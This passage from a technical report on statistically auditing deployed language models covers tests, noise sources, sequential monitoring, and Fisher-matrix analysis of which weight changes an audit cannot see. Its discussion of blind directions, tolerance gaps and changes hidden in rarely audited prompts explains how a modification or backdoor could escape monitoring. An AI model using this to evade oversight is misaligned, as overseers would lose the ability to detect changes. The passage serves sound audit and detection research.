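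Planting one change of each kind is not enough to show how well a test detects that kind of change. In *API-TAIL*'s trials with long responses, the count had a power of 0.69 when 10% of requests went to an older Qwen model hosted by one provider. When those requests went to the same model on its developer's platform, the power was zero, even with 400 requests.

If a test has low power on a planted change, the test may be unsuited to that change or there may be too few samples. The auditor can tell which by running the likelihood-ratio test for that change on the same samples. Suppose that, with false alarms at 5%, the likelihood-ratio test detects the planted change 95% of the time and the auditor's chosen test detects it 6% of the time. The samples then contain enough evidence, but the chosen test doesn't use it. If the likelihood-ratio test also detects the change only 6% of the time, no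 other test will do better on those samples at the same false-alarm rate, and the auditor needs more samples or more sensitive prompts.

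## Telling a modification from ordinary variation over time

The calculations so far mostly assume that an unmodified model has one fixed output distribution. In a real service, the same weights produce slightly different probabilities across requests and servers. An auditor who monitors the service for months has to distinguish this variation from modifications. The auditor also runs the test many times, and each run is another chance of a false alarm.

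### Why an unmodified model gives different outputs

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model computes a huge number of sums for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that an unchanged model can return different outputs for the same request because the order of additions changes with the size of the batch the server is processing. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If a server processes exactly the same batch of requests twice, it returns the same outputs. Many engineers blame the parallel cores of a graphics chip (GPU), which can finish their work in a random order, but this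 is rarely the cause.

The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload with a smaller model.

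Hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's responses differed between combinations on over 90% of a set of mathematics problems when it used the 16-bit bfloat16 format, but on only 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers takes about twice the memory and time.

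In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and gave both about 46.65% in another. The gap between the two logits was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. This difference matches a single rounding step for a bfloat16 logit between 16 and 32.

### Random noise and systematic shifts

Random noise lowers the Fisher information. Suppose that an auditor can see log-probabilities, and that each measurement is the true value plus normally distributed noise with covariance matrix N. The Fisher matrix for the weights is then

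F = JᵀN⁻¹J,

where J here gives the rate at which each log-probability changes with each weight. An independent second source of noise adds its own covariance to N, which can only reduce ΔᵀFΔ. For example, if noise moves the gap between two logits by 0.05 (one standard deviation), each measurement carries 1/0.05² = 400 units of information about the gap. A second source of the same size reduces this to 200, and the auditor needs twice as many samples.

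More samples compensate for noise only if the noise varies independently between requests. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.500 on the servers where the auditor collected the reference data, and with probability 0.503 on a newer type of GPU. The provider moves the unmodified model to the new GPUs. A test with 27,000 samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% then raises a false alarm 25% of the time. With a million samples, it raises one almost every time, because the extra samples measure the harmless shift more precisely.

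Differences between servers can also limit power. Suppose that the probability of "yes" varies between servers with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that all of an auditor's requests go to one server, chosen at random. A modification that raises the probability by 0.01 then shifts it by only two standard deviations, so even with unlimited samples the power cannot exceed 64% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Spreading the requests over ten servers reduces the standard deviation to 0.0016 and removes most of the problem. An auditor usually can't choose the server, but can send requests at different times of day and from different places.

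### Why noisy log-probabilities are still informative

A sampled token is much noisier than a log-probability. Suppose two tokens are equally likely on a prompt, and a modification shifts the gap between their logits by 0.01. The table compares three ways to observe the shift when numerical noise moves the gap by 0.05, with error rates of 5% each.

| Observation | Fisher information about the gap | Samples |
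|---|---|---|
| Token sampled at temperature 1 | 0.25 | 433,000 |
| Token returned at temperature 0 | 255 | 430 |
| Log-probabilities | 400 | 270 |

At temperature 1, random sampling hides the shift far more than numerical noise does. At temperature 0, the token shows only which logit was higher in that request, which is the sign of a normally distributed measurement of the difference between them. Near a tie, this sign carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the measurement itself. This helps explain why border inputs detect changes nearly as well as log-probabilities in practice.

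Log-probabilities also cover tokens an auditor would almost never see in the output. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears on average once in a thousand samples, but if it is on the list the service returns, every response includes its log-probability.

### Log-probability tracking

The method that Chauvin and colleagues call log-probability tracking uses the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output. The service also returns the log-probabilities of the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, depending on the provider. The auditor collects N responses at each of two times (ten in the experiments) and computes

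S = (1/k) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i at the two times and k is the number of tokens that appear in any response. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.

To allow for noise, the auditor sets the threshold by shuffling the responses between the two groups, as in Model Equality Testing. The auditor doesn't need to know where the noise comes from, but the responses must be interchangeable, and they aren't if each group came from a different server. The auditor would then mistake the difference between servers for a change to the model.

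Chauvin and colleagues mixed their test prompts with three times as many ordinary user requests in each batch to reproduce the noise of a busy service. They counted a change as reliably detected if the ROC AUC was at least 0.9. By that standard, their method could detect either one step of ordinary fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions detected removal only when at least one weight in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01. Running the method hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions.

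These experiments reproduced the noise from changing batches but not the noise from a mixed fleet of GPUs, so sensitivity on a commercial service may be lower. The statistic also weights every token equally. A test based on JᵀN⁻¹J would give less weight to tokens with noisier log-probabilities and might detect smaller changes.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the next day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

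None of the 37 has a confirmed cause. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the names of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, which suggests a harmless change to the software that converts tokens to text.

The count probably leaves out many small changes. An S of 1.0 means a typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, which is a very large shift for a method that can detect one step of fine-tuning. Comparing neighbouring days also misses changes that providers introduce gradually over several weeks. The method works only where providers return log-probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

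### Allowing for harmless differences

Chauvin and colleagues don't distinguish between a new model and new hardware, because any systematic difference can affect whether researchers can reproduce a result. Testing for exact equality makes sense if the aim is reproducibility. But a regulator may only want to know whether an approved model is still in use, and with enough samples, a test for exact equality will also report a change whenever the provider replaces its GPUs.

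*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the first tokens of the responses with an earlier set. In December 2025, the system reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model at another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer triggered none. With alarms this frequent, an auditor could not use them to recognise a new modification at DeepInfra.

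A provider that cooperates can remove much of the noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option for repeatable outputs in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Apart from batch size, most sources of numerical variation stay fixed while a model is running, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of outputs computed on four types of Nvidia GPU. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor share the random seed used for sampling, so the auditor can work out almost exactly which tokens should appear. The method detected 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999.

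Without that cooperation, the auditor can change the null hypothesis from no difference between the two distributions to a distance of at most some tolerance ε. In the example with the new GPUs, the auditor might allow a shift of up to 0.003 in the probability of "yes". To detect a shift of 0.01, the test must then distinguish 0.510 from 0.503 instead of from 0.500, which takes about 55,000 samples instead of 27,000. Collecting more samples no longer causes false alarms about the hardware, but the auditor can no longer detect modifications smaller than the tolerance.

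### E-values and repeated testing

The usual 5% false-alarm rate applies to a test run once, on a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating the test as data arrive raises the rate, because random variation can cross the threshold at any repetition. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems that grade other models, repeated a test with a 5% threshold after every observation. On two datasets with no drift, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one and 67% on the other.

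E-values avoid this problem. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an average of at most one under the null hypothesis. They explain it as a bet in which the auditor pays one dollar before seeing the data and receives E dollars afterwards, where E is the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

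The likelihood ratio Q(y)/P(y) is an e-value, because its average under P is ΣQ(y), which is one. When the modification raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.51, the auditor's money grows by 2% with each "yes" and shrinks by 2% with each "no". The auditor reinvests everything at each step, so these changes multiply. If the model is unmodified, the chance that one dollar ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, an auditor could profit on average by stopping at 20 dollars, which is impossible because the average profit from these bets is zero. In general, an auditor who reports a change when the money reaches 1/α dollars has a false-alarm rate of at most α, even if the auditor checks after every sample and continues indefinitely.

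The sequential test can also save samples. Under the modified model, the logarithm of the money rises by an average of 0.0002 per sample, so it takes about 15,000 samples on average to reach ln 20, or 3.0, compared with the 27,000 that the fixed-size test needed for 95% power. Some runs take much longer, and if nothing has changed, the test usually never ends unless the auditor sets a limit.

But the bet has to be roughly the right size. If the auditor bets as though the probability were Q′ when it is actually Q, the logarithm of the auditor's wealth grows by D(Q ‖ P) − D(Q ‖ Q′) per sample on average. If the original probability is 0.5 and the modified one is 0.51, betting on 0.52 produces almost no average growth. An auditor who doesn't know the modification in advance can learn from earlier samples how to bet on later ones.

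### The behavioural shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, combine such learning with a tolerance. The auditor sends each prompt to both the reference model and the served model, then uses an automatic classifier to rate each response between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the two ratings b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, tries to assign higher values to the reference model's ratings than to the served model's. The auditor multiplies the money by

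[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

The network's values stay between −½ and ½, so this factor is never negative. The distance between the models is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The factor is therefore an e-value for the null hypothesis that the distance is within the tolerance, and the auditor can check the total after every batch.

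Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero. They used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and a 5% false-alarm limit, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples to detect versions that had changed more. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

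To choose the tolerance ε, they measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on each of five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. With ε = 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five models every time. One of them, fine-tuned on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

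The test for translation used a tolerance of about 0.0072, the distance that results from adding worked examples to the prompt. It distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly every run after 100 samples.

The same approach would suit hardware noise. An auditor could measure the distances between several servers known to run the approved model and set ε just above the largest. The test may then miss a distance only slightly greater than ε, however many samples the auditor collects. This is because the money grows in the long run only if the average of ln[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] is greater than ε, and this average is always smaller than the distance. The proof that the test eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance assumes that the network makes the average exceed ε whenever the distance does.

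A toxicity test also cannot detect a modification that leaves toxicity unchanged. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to detect backdoors, which affect very few prompts.

### How soon an auditor can detect a change

A single running bet is a poor way to monitor a service that may change after a long period of stability. While the model is unmodified, the auditor slowly loses money. In the "yes" or "no" example, the logarithm of the auditor's money falls by about 200 over a million samples. If the modification then begins, the auditor needs another million samples to get back to one dollar.

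The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[Q(yₙ)/P(yₙ)]).

The auditor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Monitoring has no fixed end, so the auditor limits the mean time to a false alarm, γ, instead of the false-alarm rate of a single test. As Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain, setting b to ln γ guarantees a mean time of at least γ samples. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as γ grows, the shortest achievable worst-case average delay approaches

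ln γ / D(Q ‖ P),

and that CUSUM achieves it. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM with an exactly tuned threshold is optimal for every γ, not only in the limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of the formula: the auditor has to collect ln γ nats of evidence, and each sample supplies D(Q ‖ P) nats on average.

If a modification provides 0.0002 nats per sample and the test averages one false alarm per million samples, ln γ is 13.8 and the formula gives a detection delay of about 69,000 samples. At one request a minute, that is a delay of 48 days and a false alarm about every two years.

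Like the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the formula describes a limit and can be far off for small changes. When the evidence per sample is this weak, W takes a long time to reach even a low threshold by chance. A standard approximation treats W as a continuous random process. For a threshold b and a divergence per sample of KL, it gives a mean time to a false alarm of (eᵇ − b − 1)/KL and a worst-case average delay of (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)/KL. A threshold of 5.3 is then enough for one false alarm per million samples, and the delay is about 22,000 samples, or 15 days. The threshold of 13.8 would give one false alarm in about five billion samples, which is far less often than the auditor asked for. Halme and Koivunen recommend finding the threshold by simulation.

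The formula predicts changes in the delay more reliably than the delay itself. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the evidence required. In the example, this takes about 11,500 more samples.

CUSUM also assumes that the auditor knows both distributions, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls impractical for the outputs of generative AI. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces the likelihood ratio with e-values. In one version, the auditor adds a dollar to a running total before each sample and bets all of it. If nothing has changed, the total after n samples averages at most n dollars. An auditor who raises an alarm when the total reaches γ dollars must therefore have put in at least γ dollars on average before a false alarm, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least γ samples.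 This holds without a full description of either distribution, as long as each bet is fair given everything the auditor has seen.

Dependence between samples can break that condition. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a monitor should compare each observation with its expected distribution given the past, because users, documents and earlier responses all affect what comes next. An auditor who sends fixed prompts in new sessions avoids most of this dependence, though server load still makes neighbouring requests dependent. Reusing a baseline also makes comparisons dependent. In the monitoring system that Leshin and colleagues describe, an unusual first set of responses would make every later comparison look suspicious, so multiplying e-values from those comparisons could overstate the evidence. The system produced no false alarms in their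 controlled trials, but it took 18 further checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's service unintentionally changed the outputs of several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a "small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4's responses between August 5 and September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. Another affected some responses from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and said users' reports helped it find the causes. Willison (2025) reports that an earlier fault in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had lasted 56.5 hours.

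A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect. If a bug changes the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60 in a tenth of requests, an auditor needs 27,000 samples to detect it, which takes 19 days at one request a minute. If the bug affects only 1% of requests, the auditor needs a hundred times as many samples, which takes about five years. The auditor also needs a baseline from before the fault. An auditor who began monitoring Sonnet 4 in mid-August would have recorded some degraded responses as normal.

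Detection is much faster if the fault produces text that the reference model would never write. Even if only 1% of responses contain such text, about 300 requests, or five hours at the same rate, are usually enough to reveal it. Anthropic's notice does not describe what the degraded responses looked like, so it is unclear which of these cases was closer to what happened.

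## Measuring which directions an audit cannot see

An auditor who has the reference model's weights can look for an audit's blind spots before sending any requests. For a small change Δ, the evidence per sample is ½ΔᵀF_πΔ, so the blind spots are the directions in which the Fisher matrix F_π is zero or very small. The audit can miss a change in one of these directions because no output depends on it, because the auditor never sends the prompts that would reveal it, or because its effect on the audited outputs is too small to detect with the number of samples taken.

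### Three kinds of blind direction

A tiny network can have all three. It reads a number x and computes a score for "yes",

z = b·max(0, ax) + c·max(0, x − 1.9) + d·max(0, x − 3),

which the logistic function converts to a probability. Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero unless its input is positive. In the reference model, a and b are 1, and c and d are 0. The auditor sends x = 1 half the time and x = 2 the other half.

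In the earlier two-weight network, doubling a and halving b changes no output. Weight changes that leave every output the same are called symmetries. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes two that every fully connected ReLU network has: this rescaling, and swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights. The Fisher matrix describes only small changes, so it doesn't show swaps, which change the weights in a single jump. Symmetries are harmless unless someone processes the weights further, for example by rounding them, which could affect the rescaled network differently from the original.

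The weight d is more worrying. Its neuron outputs zero at x = 1 and x = 2, so the Fisher information about d is exactly zero under this audit distribution. Changing d to −8 does not affect the audited answers, but it lowers the probability of "yes" from 98% to 2% when a user sends x = 4. The audit cannot detect this change with any number of samples at x = 1 and x = 2, but a few samples at x = 4 would reveal it.

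The weight c weakly affects the audit. Its neuron outputs 0.1 at x = 2, so raising c from 0 to 0.1 raises the score there by 0.01. ΔᵀFΔ is then about 0.000005, and the auditor needs about 2.1 million samples to detect the change with error rates of 5% each. This is a low-Fisher direction, and the auditor can detect changes along it with more samples or better prompts.

The Fisher matrix of this audit has eigenvalues of 0.617, 0.00017, 0 and 0. One zero comes from the harmless trade-off between a and b and the other from d, but the auditor cannot tell them apart from the matrix alone and has to try other prompts. If the auditor adds the prompt x = 4, only one zero remains.

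Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, compare two counts for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first is the number of independent directions of weight change that alter the outputs on a given batch of inputs, and the second is the largest number that any batch could give. The first count is smaller when some directions leave the outputs on the chosen batch unchanged but would alter them on other inputs. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, had already shown that symmetries keep such counts below the number of weights.

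During training, the count on the training and test images fell, while the largest possible count stayed close to the number of weights. So most directions that were blind on those images were not symmetries, and some other input would have revealed them.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also prove that a large enough random batch almost always reaches the largest count. This is less reassuring for language models, because a random prompt will almost never contain a particular ten-word phrase. An auditor can prove that a direction is not a symmetry by finding one prompt where moving along it changes the output, but failing to find one does not prove that the direction is a symmetry. Some symmetries are also hard to recognise. Grigsby and colleagues describe neurons that no input can activate, so small changes to their weights never affect the output. On the audited prompts, an auditor cannot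 distinguish such a neuron from the one attached to d.

### Estimating the Fisher matrix

A model with a billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, so auditors have to work with samples. They draw a prompt from π, sample an output from the reference model, and compute the score s by backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training. The average of ssᵀ over many draws approaches F_π.

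To check one specific change Δ, the auditor doesn't need the full matrix, because ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (Δᵀs)², and each draw gives one value of (Δᵀs)². If Δᵀs is roughly normal, 100 draws give a standard error of about 14% of the true value. The estimate is much worse when the change affects only rare prompts. If it affects one prompt in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 100 draws include none of the affected prompts, in which case the estimate is zero.

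Finding blind directions without a candidate is harder. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, write the matrix as a product of gradients, with one gradient for each of C outputs on each of N inputs. Its rank, the number of directions with non-zero information, is therefore at most CN. An auditor who samples a single output for each of m prompts has m gradients, so the estimated matrix has rank at most m. With 100 gradients and a billion weights, at least 999,999,900 directions appear blind, whatever the true matrix is.

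Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and every direction carries 1 unit of information, so the audit has no blind spots. A Fisher information matrix estimated from 100 gradients has 900 eigenvalues of zero and 100 between about 5 and 17, so the audit appears to detect changes very well in a tenth of the space and not at all in the rest. The auditor can expose the error by computing new gradients and using them to measure the information along the apparently blind directions again. In this example, the result is about 1 unit.

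Several approximations make the matrix smaller. A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight, the average of its squared gradient. It ignores that the effects of two weights can cancel, so it can make a blind direction look visible. In the tiny network, raising a to 1.1 and lowering b to 1/1.1 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the diagonal approximation predicts that about 1,900 samples will reveal the change. A block approximation keeps the entries within each layer and drops those between layers. It makes the same mistake because a and b belong to different layers.

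In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) tested the block approximation on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They multiplied random vectors by the full matrix and by its layer blocks, then compared the results. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31, which implies that a layer's own block supplied only about a tenth of the squared length of the full result. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the error was 1.21, which is worse than approximating the whole matrix by zero. The Fisher matrix is closely related to the Hessian but not the same, so its error may differ in size.

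A random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient from a billion numbers to a few thousand and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Those dot products are enough to recover the large eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions an audit detects well. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the squared length is accurate to about 2%. A direction that contributes only a millionth of the squared length is lost in that error, so projections are bad at finding the directions an audit misses.

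The Lanczos algorithm is slower but reaches much smaller eigenvalues. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix F, which doesn't require storing F because Fv is the average of s(sᵀv). In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million weights (not counting those that represent its vocabulary), using 10 million tokens of web text and 16 GPUs. They could resolve eigenvalues down to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. Below that limit, the method cannot distinguish a weak direction from a null one.

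### The empirical Fisher

Some researchers compute gradients for the answers recorded in a dataset instead of answers sampled from the model. Machine learning researchers call the resulting matrix the empirical Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warns that it differs from the true Fisher matrix in "subtle but very important ways". The name is confusing because statisticians also use it for a different matrix, the one an auditor needs, which combines recorded inputs with the model's own output probabilities.

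The two-token model shows how large the error can be. If the recorded answer is "yes" and the model gives it probability p, the true Fisher information about the log-odds is p(1 − p), but the empirical version is (1 − p)², which is (1 − p)/p times the true value. The empirical Fisher is therefore 99 times too large when p = 0.01 and 99 times too small when p = 0.99, in which case an auditor would wrongly conclude that the direction is nearly blind.

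Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the problem is general. As a model learns to reproduce its training labels, the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero even if the true Fisher doesn't. The two agree if there is enough data and the model's probabilities match the process that generated it, but the researchers think this is unlikely in practice. They also point out that replacing each training label with one sampled from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with no extra computation.

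### Measured spectra

In the 2000s, physicists called models "sloppy" when their predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. They found this pattern throughout systems biology, with eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) derived a similar result for very wide neural networks with random weights, where most eigenvalues are close to zero and the largest is huge. In a 2019 paper, they added that a network that sorts inputs into C classes has C exceptionally large eigenvalues.

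Picozzi measured the Fisher geometry of trained language models. He made small changes to activations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights and compared the resulting KL divergence with the quadratic formula's prediction. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the range was 0.948 to 1.224, so the formula was at worst about 20% too low.

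He also computed the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for the last activation before the output. The 2nd through 80th eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/rank, so the 40th was about half the 20th. This held for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The calculation used the 512 most likely tokens, which covered about 90% of the probability on average, and using the full vocabulary gave the same pattern.

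Token probabilities explain much of this decay. Picozzi multiplied each token's probability by a measure of how far the token's output weights lie from the average, then sorted the products. In models he had not used to design the method, the sorted list typically predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues to within a factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

However, an activation has at most a few thousand dimensions, and each of these spectra describes only one prompt, so they do not determine the spectrum for a billion weights averaged over an audit distribution. A weight affects the output through the activations on every prompt, and a direction that strongly affects the output on one prompt may have little or no effect on another.

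Meterez and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix for the weights themselves. This matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if the logits depend linearly on the weights. Kunstner and colleagues explain that it equals the Fisher matrix for models with a softmax output. The eigenvalues from roughly the 100,000th to the 10 millionth fell approximately as 1/rank^0.96.

The runs with small and medium training batches also had a group of larger eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. This resembles the earlier result for classifiers, since a language model predicts tokens as a classifier predicts classes. The directions for these larger eigenvalues lay mostly in the output layer, while those for smaller eigenvalues were spread across all layers in proportion to the number of weights in each.

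Meterez and colleagues studied only one size of model and one architecture, so the exponent may differ in much larger models. The Hessian's eigenvalues fell more slowly, as about 1/rank^0.65, so measurements of the Hessian are not a good substitute. Granziol and Juarev give spectra for models as large as an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, but they measured that model's Hessian with only ten Lanczos steps. This resolves eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest, which gives almost no information about blind directions. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a power-law limit on the Hessian's eigenvalues in a Llama model with 7 billion weights, but it uses the layer-by-layer approximation that failed in the other tests.

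### The curvature of refusal behaviour

The choice of prompts and answers can change the spectrum a great deal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured empirical Fisher matrices on 100 harmful requests with refusals as the recorded answers and, for comparison, on 100 science questions with correct answers. They computed the 64 largest eigenvalues for each part of each layer separately.

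In the original model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Additional safety training then lowered the largest refusal eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmless examples, which also made it much less likely to refuse, raised the largest refusal eigenvalue in one part of the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a few directions, that safety training flattens the geometry around them, and that fine-tuning sharpens it again near the output.

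The second and third conclusions are doubtful because the measurement used recorded refusals. Safety training teaches the model to produce refusals, and the 100 requests came from the safety training data. The empirical Fisher would therefore fall even if the true Fisher matrix changed much less. In the two-token model, raising the probability of the recorded answer from 0.50 to 0.95 lowers the empirical Fisher a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025, but lowers the true Fisher information only about fivefold. Fine-tuning then makes refusals less likely, which raises the empirical Fisher again. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from each model would show how much of the effect is real.

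The first conclusion is better supported because it comes from comparing two sets of 100 examples on the same model. But refusals tend to use similar wording, which would make their gradients similar and concentrate the spectrum. Also, with only 100 gradients, every matrix in the study has a rank of at most 100.

The researchers also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance scores. This is weak evidence that the last layer is responsible for the lost margin, because that layer's activations almost completely determine the next token, wherever in the network the change occurred.

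The concentration would mean that the model's responses to harmful requests are sensitive to changes in a few directions but provide little information about the rest. An audit using only such requests could quickly detect some changes to refusal behaviour but miss changes in many other directions.

### How many directions an audit resolves

An auditor can summarise a spectrum by counting the directions in which n samples are enough to detect a change of a given size. Let λᵢ be the i-th largest eigenvalue of F_π and δ the length of the step that the auditor wants to detect. With error rates of 5% each, the audit resolves direction i if

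nδ²λᵢ ≥ 10.8.

If the eigenvalues fall as λ₁/i, the number of resolved directions is nδ²λ₁/10.8, which is proportional to the number of samples n. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², the number of resolved directions grows only as √n.

Picozzi uses a smoother count, called the effective dimension:

N_eff(α) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

A direction with an eigenvalue far above α adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with an eigenvalue far below α adds almost 0. If α is set to 10.8/(nδ²), a direction exactly at the detection threshold adds 1/2. The table gives both counts for a model with a billion directions and a 1/rank spectrum, assuming 100 samples are enough to detect a step along the most visible direction.

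| Samples | Directions resolved | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 6.9 million |

The effective dimension is larger because it sums small contributions from a huge number of barely visible directions. An auditor looking for a change along one direction should use the first count. Even with a million samples, the audit resolves only one in every 100,000 directions, and resolving all of them would take 100 billion samples.

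These counts assume the auditor tests each direction separately and knows in advance which one to test. With a million samples, a chi-squared test for an unknown direction could cover only about 800 directions instead of 10,000.

Both counts also depend on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues decay at nearly the same rate before and after rescaling each weight as the training algorithm does, so the counts' growth with n may be fairly robust, but the number of directions resolved at a particular n is less so.

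An audit can have many blind directions and still detect most real modifications. In the example in the table, a step of length δ in a random direction would take about 4.7 billion samples to detect, because almost all of it lies along weak directions. But training steps are far from random. Meterez and colleagues compared the gradient of the training loss with the Fisher matrix at the end of training and found that the gradient's squared component along direction i fell roughly as 1/i^1.1 to 1/i^1.2. If this pattern holds across all billion directions, a training step of the same length δ takes only about 400 to 600 samples to detect, which would help explain why the detectors described earlier can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

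## How much harm a change hidden in those directions can do

A blind direction is dangerous only if moving along it changes the model's behaviour on prompts that matter, such as requests for help with a crime or instructions to an agent that can move money. Suppose the auditor can specify these prompts, and call their distribution the harm distribution. Let F_a be the Fisher matrix averaged over the audited prompts and F_h the same matrix averaged over the harm distribution. A small change Δ gives the auditor ½ΔᵀF_aΔ nats of evidence per sample and alters the outputs on the harm distribution by ½ΔᵀF_hΔ nats.

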